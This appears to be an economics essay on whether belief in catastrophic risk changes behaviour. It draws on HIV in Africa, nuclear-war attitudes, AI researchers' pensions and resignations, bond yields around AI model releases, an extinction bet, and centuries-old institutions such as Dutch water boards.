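HIV is a useful test of whether danger makes people more careful, because people who use condoms or have fewer partners get most of the protection themselves. By 2012, researchers had found surprisingly little change in sexual behaviour in sub-Saharan Africa, where 5% to 10% of adults had the virus. In *HIV and sexual behavior change*, Oster (2012) asked whether the competing-risks effect partly explained this.

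Her example compares a man who expects to live another 11 years with one who expects to live another 50. Untreated HIV kills about ten years after infection, so it would shorten the first man's life by one year and the second man's by 40. The second man therefore has far more reason to change his behaviour to avoid infection.

Oster could not simply compare places with more and less HIV, because risky sex spreads the virus. In her data, from household surveys in 14 countries between 2001 and 2007, places with more HIV had slightly more risky behaviour, which could suggest that the epidemic had made people careless. She therefore used each place's distance from the centre of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, near where the virus probably began to spread among humans. Because the virus took time to travel, more distant places tended to have less of it for reasons unrelated to their own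 habits. Distance did not predict education, household possessions or how many older people had had sex before marriage, in most cases before the epidemic.

With this correction, people responded to the danger. Among married people, a doubling of HIV prevalence reduced the share with more than one partner by about 20%, and the share who had several partners and used no condom by about 30%. The evidence for unmarried people was weaker.

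Oster then looked at whether people responded less where they were more likely to die of something else. She had no good figures for adult deaths from other causes, so she used three substitutes.

The first was the death rate among children between two and six, an age range that excludes most children who die of HIV. Married people changed their behaviour less where more of these children died, but the difference was modest. Where no children of that age died, a doubling of HIV prevalence lowered the share with several partners by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points on average.

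The second was malaria, which Oster predicted from temperature and rainfall so that local precautions would not affect the measure. Risky behaviour fell where there was no malaria and rose where there was a lot of it. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is too large. Malaria causes only about 3% of adult deaths from causes other than HIV, so it can hardly change how many years an adult expects to live. Competing risks might explain why people in malarial areas took fewer precautions against HIV than others did, but not why they took more risks than before. Places with climates that suit malaria probably differ in other ways that matter.

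Her third test, which used deaths in childbirth, is more convincing. Childbirth causes about 30% of non-HIV deaths among women aged 15 to 44, and it threatens young women more than older ones. Oster compared younger with older women in the same places, then subtracted the same difference among men. Where childbirth was more dangerous, young women changed their behaviour less than older women. A local custom or a shortage of clinics could not easily produce this pattern unless it affected young women in particular.

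On this evidence, the competing-risks effect is real, but it comes from dangers other than the one people are trying to avoid. A high risk of dying in childbirth weakened the response to HIV, while a higher risk of HIV strengthened it. The LessWrong commenter's claim that believing in a danger gives people an incentive to avoid it holds up fairly well for married couples and HIV, where each person's precautions protect them personally.

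Knowing how to avoid HIV seemed to matter less than how long people could expect to live. Oster found that people did not change their sexual behaviour more in response to HIV in places where more of them knew that condoms or having a single partner would protect them. Her measure of knowledge was imperfect, and health campaigns may have concentrated on places where people were slow to change, but the result is a reason not to assume that information alone changes behaviour.

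### Why most people did nothing about nuclear war

Individuals had no precaution against nuclear war equivalent to using a condom to avoid HIV. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of Americans, going back to 1945. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. By the 1980s, about 70% rated their chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske concludes that ordinary people were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

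At the usual value of a statistical life, removing a danger of that size would be worth more than $3 million to each person. Yet most people did not write to a politician, sign a petition, or join or support an organisation. They seldom even worried about it. Fiske compares them with a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, believed she could not change the odds, and went on with her normal life.

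People were much more willing to support a policy than to work for one. In one study, 77% of respondents favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union also accepted it, with little difference between men and women or between rich and poor. They did not support a freeze by the United States alone. Agreeing with a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people would have given up. But it fits the earlier argument that selfish people can support a joint measure even if none of them would make the sacrifice alone.

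Fiske also looked at the small minority who did act. Some campaigned against nuclear weapons, and others, known as survivalists, prepared to live through a war.

| | Could the war be prevented? | Could they survive it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Little sense that they could affect it | Probably not | Favoured a mutual freeze, but took no action |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes, if citizens worked together | No | Wrote to politicians, gave money, joined groups |
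| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food, made evacuation plans |

Survivalists are the easiest to explain by self-interest. A shelter protects only the family that builds it, so survivalists could justify a large expense on purely selfish grounds if they were right that a war was likely and that a shelter would save them.

Activists are harder to explain. Some studies found that they thought war more likely than other people did, but at least one did not, so a stronger belief in the danger cannot be the whole reason they acted. They differed more clearly in thinking about war more often, imagining its results more vividly, and having friends or relatives who approved of their activism. They also believed that political action works and that they were capable of it, which psychologists call political efficacy.

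Believing that citizens *together* can prevent a war gives a selfish person no reason to join them. Suppose that writing a letter to a senator takes an hour, which the writer values at $30, and that the writer values their own survival at $10 million. The letter is then worth writing for their own safety if it lowers their chance of dying in a war by three in a million. About 110,000 letters with that effect would eliminate a one-in-three risk, so in any larger campaign the average letter must reduce the risk by less. Some activists may have overestimated their influence. Others presumably cared about people besides themselves, or liked being part of the movement.

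Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, likewise trace the general inaction to a sense that one person's actions make no difference. They conclude that teaching people about the danger will achieve little unless people also come to feel that their own actions matter. This may well be good advice for a campaign. But if people do nothing because they correctly judge that their own effort will hardly change their own risk, a campaign can recruit them through self-interest only by persuading them of something false. It would be more honest to appeal to their concern for others, or to ask for something that requires almost no sacrifice.

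In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. The broadcast was an unplanned test of what happens when people become more aware of a danger but gain no more influence over it. Fiske reports that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving, and some became more worried. Viewers and non-viewers alike thought about nuclear war more often, probably because of the publicity around the film, but this faded after several weeks. The film did not change support for arms control or people's sense of their own political influence, and it did not prompt large numbers of letters to Congress or the White House. Some people did contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

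The film therefore increased fear without increasing action much, as Fuld and Nevin would have expected. This result does not prove that people would have done more if they had felt more influential. The surveys can't show this either, because people may come to feel influential after they start campaigning.

People with the same estimate of the danger of nuclear war could make opposite choices about how to live, depending on what they cared about and whether they thought anything could be done. One study that Fiske cites divided people into types. "Hedonists" thought nuclear war very likely and saw this as a reason to enjoy themselves now, which is the impatience that Slemrod looked for in the savings data. "Altruistic fatalists" also thought war quite possible and believed no one could prevent it, but they concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. "Disarmists"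 worried the most.

Most of this evidence is now 40 years old. Kause (2026) led a review of research since the Cold War on what people believe, feel and do about nuclear weapons. It found that interest has revived, but that most studies are still scattered and one-off. Nobody seems to have followed a large group of people for long enough to see whether those whose fear rises begin to campaign.

### Pensions and the risk from AI

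Some people who work on AI have reacted as Slemrod's theory predicts. In online discussions, people in the field have described colleagues who pay only the minimum into a pension because they doubt they will live to collect it. Others who take the risk just as seriously keep contributing.

Contributing to a pension is usually still worthwhile despite a risk of catastrophe. Suppose a 35-year-old plans to retire at 65 and thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will have killed everyone by then. Their expected pension is a quarter smaller, which is equivalent to losing about one percentage point of return a year for 30 years. An employer who adds 50 cents to each dollar contributed more than makes up for this loss, and would do so for any risk below one in three. A 75% chance of catastrophe is equivalent to losing about 4.5 points a year, which would make a pension a poor investment for most people.

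Retirement saving is a poor guide to what people fear. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has little reason to put money aside, as does someone who expects a catastrophe. And someone who wants to leave a well-paid job to campaign for safety may need savings to live on, so the people most determined to prevent a catastrophe could be saving more than their colleagues. A researcher who stops contributing to a pension may have given up hope or be spending the money on prevention.

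### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and left without any shares in it. He had spent three years helping to train models at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares.

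Neither report puts a value on the shares. If they would have brought him $1 million, and he valued his own life at $10 million, his departure would have had to lower his chance of dying by ten percentage points for the added safety to be worth the money he gave up. One researcher's resignation cannot lower the risk nearly that much, since the company can hire somebody else. His belief only slightly reduced what the shares were worth to him. Shares that he could not sell for three years would be worth 10% less to someone who saw a 10% chance that everyone would be dead by then.

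So fear for his own life, however sincere, is not enough to explain his decision. His own account points to another motive. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore." A person can want no part in something dangerous without expecting that leaving will make them safer. He then chose to speak publicly, and his post got more than 100 million views. That gave him far more influence than a resignation normally would, though probably still not enough for self-interest alone to justify what he gave up.

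Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, because a researcher who wanted only attention could have waited two months. He still holds stock in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. That stock may have made leaving easier to afford, but it hardly explains his message, since the limits he wants could reduce its value.

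Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger held much the same beliefs but stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was right about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He nevertheless thought Anthropic was trying its best. Both men said that current models pose little danger and that they worry about later systems that improve themselves. They disagree about whether working inside a leading company makes the outcome better or worse, and people can't settle that question just by believing in the risk or wanting to survive.

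### Acting alone and asking for limits

Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than simply resign. He asked for more coordination between companies and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making AI models more capable. In his account, people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to win the race. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to win would lead it to do later. He also thought companies sometimes exaggerated the threat from China or from one another to justify going faster.

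A joint limit solves the problem of being overtaken, but it does not remove every selfish reason to refuse. Suppose a ban would halve a 10% risk of extinction. To a researcher who values their own survival at $10 million, that reduction is worth $500,000. They would gain from the ban if it cut the value of their shares by $200,000, but lose if it cut it by $2 million, unless their wealth also led them to value their life much more highly. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Employees who have been there longer may have a lot to gain, and their support for a limit would be the most influential.

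People who work at AI companies are an unusual group. Someone who is terrified of AI and sees no benefit in it is unlikely to apply for a job building it, and someone who becomes terrified later can leave. Those who remain are more likely to expect great benefits, to trust their own company, or to believe that they can make the technology safer from inside. Their behaviour therefore cannot show how an ordinary person would respond to a 10% risk of extinction. Newspapers also have much more reason to report on a researcher who quits and gives up a fortune than on the many who share the same fears and stay.

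## Bond prices and the record of long-lived institutions

The proposal for an eternal company assumes that long-dated assets lose value when extinction seems more likely, and that organisations able to last for centuries will spend money on dangers that may be centuries away. Economists have looked for evidence on the first assumption in government bond prices. The history of companies, charities and Dutch flood authorities provides some evidence on the second.

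### What fear of extinction should do to interest rates

A person who expects everyone to be dead in 20 years has little reason to lend money for 30. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract the remaining lenders, and the price of existing bonds falls. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, express this with the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation):

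r = ρ + σg

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying. The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and *σ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and *g* is 2%, the real rate is 3%. An extinction hazard of 1% a year would raise *ρ* to 2% and the real rate to 4%. With *ρ* at 1%, AI that made consumption grow by 30% a year would raise the real rate to 31%, because people who expect to be very rich also have little reason to save.

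High interest rates could therefore mean that investors expect either disaster or enormous wealth, but low rates should be evidence that they expect neither. Rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote in January 2023. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Even if humanity survived and the government paid in full, the buyers would get back only about 30% of their money's purchasing power, as measured by the bond's price index.

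Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect a high chance of either outcome within 30 to 50 years. They thought investors were either right or making a mistake worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. The gap between Silicon Valley's expectations and bond prices was still a puzzle in March 2026, when Halperin discussed it in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

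Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not think extinction is nearly certain, but poor evidence about moderate risks. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, a bond that makes a single payment at the end of that period should lose 10% of its value. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the yearly yield only slightly.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Fall in the bond's price | Rise in its yearly yield, starting from 1.6% |
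|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 points |
| 25% | 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 50% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 90% | 8.1 points |

The American 30-year real rate rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. Nobody could pick out the effect of a 10% extinction risk from a movement of that size. Pension funds can also hold rates down, whatever they think about AI, because they buy long inflation-linked bonds to match the pensions they have promised.

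### How good the evidence is

The theory's prediction about growth has more support than its prediction about extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth estimate by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. The paper also shows that high real rates in four rich countries tended to precede fast growth. But both fell over the same few decades, so the pattern may reflect one long decline in each rather than dozens of independent observations.

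The evidence relevant to extinction risk comes from studies of saving. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy that they would probably live longer than they thought, and these people invested more in farming and livestock. These results confirm that people save less when they expect to die sooner, as the research on nuclear fear also suggested, but they do not show that interest rates rise when everyone is in danger together. Chow and colleagues searched the literature for evidence on that question and found essentially nothing.

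A June 2026 version of their paper keeps the central claim but, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025) in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also allows for an effect in the opposite direction. If AI makes people less certain of their future income, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. That would weaken the paper's case that low rates rule out great upheaval.

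### What bonds did when new AI models appeared

In a paper revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors feared that AI would kill them, an impressive new model should have made them less willing to lend for the long term, and yields should have risen.

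Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was luck by comparing the real release dates with random dates in the same years, and by shifting the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the two methods gave a 4% and an 8% probability that chance would produce a pattern this strong. For 30 days on each side, the probabilities were 13% and 15%, which economists would not usually count as evidence of an effect.

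The pattern was clearer for releases that seemed to bring general AI closer. Andrews and Farboodi identified these from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the 30 release dates, and bond yields fell significantly around those dates. The forecast moved later around the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. The fall in yields around the 17 dates remained significant when the researchers removed any single release, but not always when they removed two or three.

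In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the yield changes could mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points with each release. "Extreme" covers both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. The reductions would total 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over 30 years, and then come to think extreme outcomes less likely as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also look for other explanations.

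They also have a test that can partly separate fear of extinction from other causes. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. For bonds of nine years or longer, the ratio did change around the releases, though the change was only marginally significant. At least part of the movement therefore came from something else, perhaps lower expected inflation.

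Several economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who depend on safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the falling yields show pessimism about growth. In their account, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default, which barely changed around the time of the releases.

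Results also depend on which models a study includes. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of open ones, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers needed to run the model). The overall effect of AI on bonds may therefore be smaller than the closed releases suggest. Fear of extinction could explain the rise around open releases, but so could an expectation of widely shared growth.

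These studies show that investors respond to AI news, but none shows that they pay less for long-dated bonds when extinction looks more likely. Inattention alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of a visible fear of extinction.

### Why believers may not move prices

The simplest explanation is that most investors think extinction is very unlikely. In that case, the eternal company's bonds could still work as intended later if evidence of danger changed their minds.

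Investors who believe in the danger may have no way to profit from being right. A ticket that pays $100 on the day after everyone dies is worthless to whoever holds it on the last day, so nobody should buy it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Betting that long-term interest rates will rise is slightly more promising, since they could rise while the investor is still alive. But that bet depends more on public opinion than on extinction, because it pays off only if many other people become frightened while the investor still has time to spend the winnings.

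Borrowing avoids that problem. Someone who could borrow $100,000 for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation would owe about $161,000 at the end. If they saw a 50% chance that nobody would be there to collect, they would expect to repay only $80,500. They could spend the money at once, and would not need anyone else to agree with them. But few private borrowers can get such a rate without collateral, and a person can enjoy only so much extra spending. If a million people with this belief each borrowed $100,000, the total would be $100 billion, about 0.02% of the world's balance sheets, which one estimate puts at $500 trillion. Interest rates would hardly change, because they depend on how hundreds of millions of people save for retirement.

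Investors who expect rapid progress in AI have made money from shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, but these gains do not help measure how much investors fear extinction. Shares can rise on hopes of large profits even if the same investors see some danger, and extinction would make shares as worthless as bonds.

Some people who expect disaster may also plan for survival, because their savings will matter only if they survive. A card player with a losing hand reasons similarly when he plays as if the one card that could save the game were still to come. This makes sense for the player if he gains nothing from playing differently when the card doesn't come. A saver, however, can enjoy the money now, and so has reason to weigh the two futures by their probabilities.

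If the people who believe in a danger are too few or can borrow too little to move prices, an eternal company faces a harder problem than public ignorance. Its managers could reduce a real danger that experts had recognised for years, and the price of the company's bonds might still not rise.

### A bet on the end of the world

A public bet from 2024 shows how someone who expects human extinction can gain from that belief, though the arrangement is awkward. Greg Colbourn, an investor, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of 2027. A sceptic, who put the risk at about one in 10 million a year, paid €10,000 upfront to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 plus inflation to the sceptic or an organisation of the sceptic's choice.

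Colbourn could gain only by being paid first, because a payment after extinction would be useless to him. He received €10,000 and, by his own estimate, had an even chance of paying €20,000, so the bet roughly broke even. The sceptic was nearly certain to double the money, which he planned to give to an animal welfare charity.

One commenter objected that Colbourn would have done better to borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 after four years. The commenter was right about the price, because doubling a sum in three years and eight months is equivalent to interest of 21% a year, here on top of inflation. The bet's extinction clause was worth nothing extra to Colbourn, since a borrower wouldn't have to repay an ordinary loan either if everyone died.

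He gave several reasons for preferring the bet. Banks had turned him down for a mortgage because his rental income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, which would have left him owing €14,200, or €16,700 if the rate had been 15% from the start, but he could have lost his collateral if the cryptocurrency crashed. He also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, and he thought PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than in 2028.

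His motive was therefore only partly financial, and hardly selfish. Giving €10,000 to a campaign does almost nothing for the giver's own safety, so a selfish person with the same beliefs would have spent the money on his own enjoyment.

The bet also required the sceptic to trust that Colbourn would pay in 2028, although a person who expects the world to end has less reason than most to protect their credit rating. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 with other people, but had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment. Setting aside €20,000 as security to receive €10,000 would defeat the purpose, because he could spend €10,000 of his own instead. Believers can thus bet only as much as other people will lend them on their word or against assets they can still use, such as a house. This is another reason to doubt that the price of a perpetual bond will reflect their opinions.

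### How long companies and endowments last

The eternal company would need about a century to grow large enough to care about extinction, but few companies last that long. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It found that of the companies trading on any given date, about half disappeared within roughly ten years, and that a company's age made little difference to its chance of disappearing. If half disappear every ten years, only about one company in 1,000 would survive for a century.

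The figure overstates the risk to bondholders because it counts mergers as company failures. A company that buys another usually takes on its debts, so the bonds can remain in force after the issuer is gone. The managers' commitment to long-term safety is not protected in the same way, and a buyer who honours every bond may still close the department that plans for the year 2300.

The companies that survived for centuries are poor models, because few people write about the similar companies that failed. Suppose 100,000 firms each have a 3% chance of failing every year. About five will still be in business after 325 years, even if none is better run than the rest. The founders' descendants may attribute this survival to prudence or family values when it was luck.

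Sumitomo, the Japanese business group, is often cited as an example of a long-lived institution. It traces its history to a seventeenth-century shop in Kyoto that sold books and medicine, and it made much of its fortune from the Besshi copper mine, which operated from 1691 to 1973. But its history is not fully continuous, because the American-led occupation dissolved the family's holding company after the Second World War and the separate businesses regrouped later.

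Sumitomo did take a long view at least once. Its mine had stripped the surrounding mountains of trees, and fumes from its smelter had ruined local crops and provoked protests by farmers. From the 1890s the company planted trees on a huge scale and moved the smelter to an island. The trees took decades to mature, but the company was under pressure to act because it had caused the damage, used the land and faced angry neighbours. A danger shared by all humanity puts none of these pressures on a single firm.

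Charitable endowments have a better claim to permanence, since their founders usually intend them to last for ever. In the Islamic *waqf*, an owner gave up a building or land so that its income would permanently support a service such as a school, a hospital or a fountain. Timur Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, explains that endowing property also protected the founder's wealth, because rulers hesitated to seize property with a sacred purpose. Founders could appoint themselves as paid managers and choose relatives to succeed them. Self-interest thus helped to create institutions that served strangers for centuries, which is roughly the aim of the eternal company.

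But the founder's instructions were hard to change, so many endowments kept paying for services that were no longer the most needed. They also grew rich enough to tempt governments to take them over. The Ottoman state brought many of them under a central administration from 1826, and Egypt's new rulers abolished family endowments in 1952 and took control of charitable ones soon afterwards. An eternal company would face both problems. Strict instructions might commit it to the wrong danger, while loose ones would let its managers turn to goals other than reducing extinction risk. By the time it was large enough to matter, it would be an attractive target for any government short of money.

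### The Dutch water boards

Dutch water boards are the closest real example of an institution that has protected people from disaster over centuries. Landowners began forming them in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries to maintain dikes and drain fields. The boards still levy their own taxes and hold their own elections.

Some of their debts have lasted almost as long. In 1648 the board in charge of a stretch of dike on the river Lek issued a perpetual bond for 1,000 guilders to pay for work on the river. Yale University now owns the bond, and the board's modern successor still pays interest of €11.35 a year. In 2015 Yale collected €136.20 for the previous 12 years.

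The bond proves that a public body can honour a promise for more than 350 years, but that may be worth little to an investor. The interest rate fell from 5% to 2.5% over that time, and inflation further reduced the value of the payments. The original loan was several years' wages for a labourer, while a year's interest today is about the price of a lunch. An issuer can survive every flood and war without preserving the value of its bonds, so managers who hold such bonds have risks other than extinction to worry about.

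The boards also made contributions compulsory. In many districts, each landowner had to maintain a section of dike in proportion to the land they held. Officials inspected the dikes, repaired neglected sections and charged the owners heavily for the work. An owner who could not meet this duty could plant a spade in the dike and leave. Whoever pulled out the spade took over the land and the duty. Money taxes, also compulsory, later replaced much of this labour.

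This solved the free-rider problem because the board governed roughly the area the dike protected. Anyone who benefited from the dike owned land behind it, and the board could take that land. Protection against extinction benefits the whole world, and no institution can tax everyone who gains from it.

Landowners also had strong reasons of their own to want the system. Drainage improved their harvest every year, and a sound dike raised the price of their land. Storm surges and river floods broke through Dutch dikes many times over the centuries, so most people would have known of a flood within living memory. If a dike has a one-in-50 chance of failing each year, a landowner with 40 years left to live has a 55% chance of seeing it fail. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within those 40 years is 4%.

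The boards did less well against rarer disasters. Before the Second World War, engineers warned that many dikes in the south-west of the country were too low. Little had changed by February 1953, when a storm surge broke through the dikes and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The national government then paid for the Delta Works, a large system of dams and barriers, and set a standard that the most populous region's defences should fail no more than once in 10,000 years.

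That standard is the best evidence in the Dutch record that people will pay for protection they will probably never need. Someone with 40 years left to live has only a 0.4% chance of experiencing a flood that severe. But Dutch voters accepted the cost after a disaster that had killed their neighbours, and a national government collected the money. Even the centuries-old boards learned only from a flood that their dikes were too low, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

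The Netherlands had some 2,600 water boards around 1950, and mergers have since reduced them to 21. The duty to keep out the water outlasted the boards that merged because the law passed it to their successors, and because the people living behind the dikes would have noticed at once if nobody had taken it over.

### Has any of them paid to prevent extinction?

No long-lived company, endowment or insurer appears to have spent money on reducing extinction risk to protect its own distant income.

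Large reinsurers, which insure other insurers, employ scientists to study storms and earthquakes because they will have to pay the claims. They don't have this reason to study extinction, which would leave no one to make a claim. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the worst year in 200, which leaves out anything much rarer, and ordinary policies exclude nuclear war.

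The Carnegie Corporation of New York, founded by Andrew Carnegie in 1911, has funded work on reducing the danger of nuclear war for decades. The MacArthur Foundation, dating from the 1970s, was one of the largest private funders of such work until it began to wind down its programme in the early 2020s. These grants show that an endowment can act on a danger to civilisation long after its founder's death. But the trustees were pursuing a charitable purpose, not protecting the endowment's future returns, and MacArthur's departure shows that trustees can drop such a cause within a few decades.

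Universities have a similar record. Oxford has taught students for more than 900 years and was home to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first research centres on existential risk. The institute opened in 2005 and relied heavily on outside donors. Oxford let it close in 2024, although the university had its own long future to protect.
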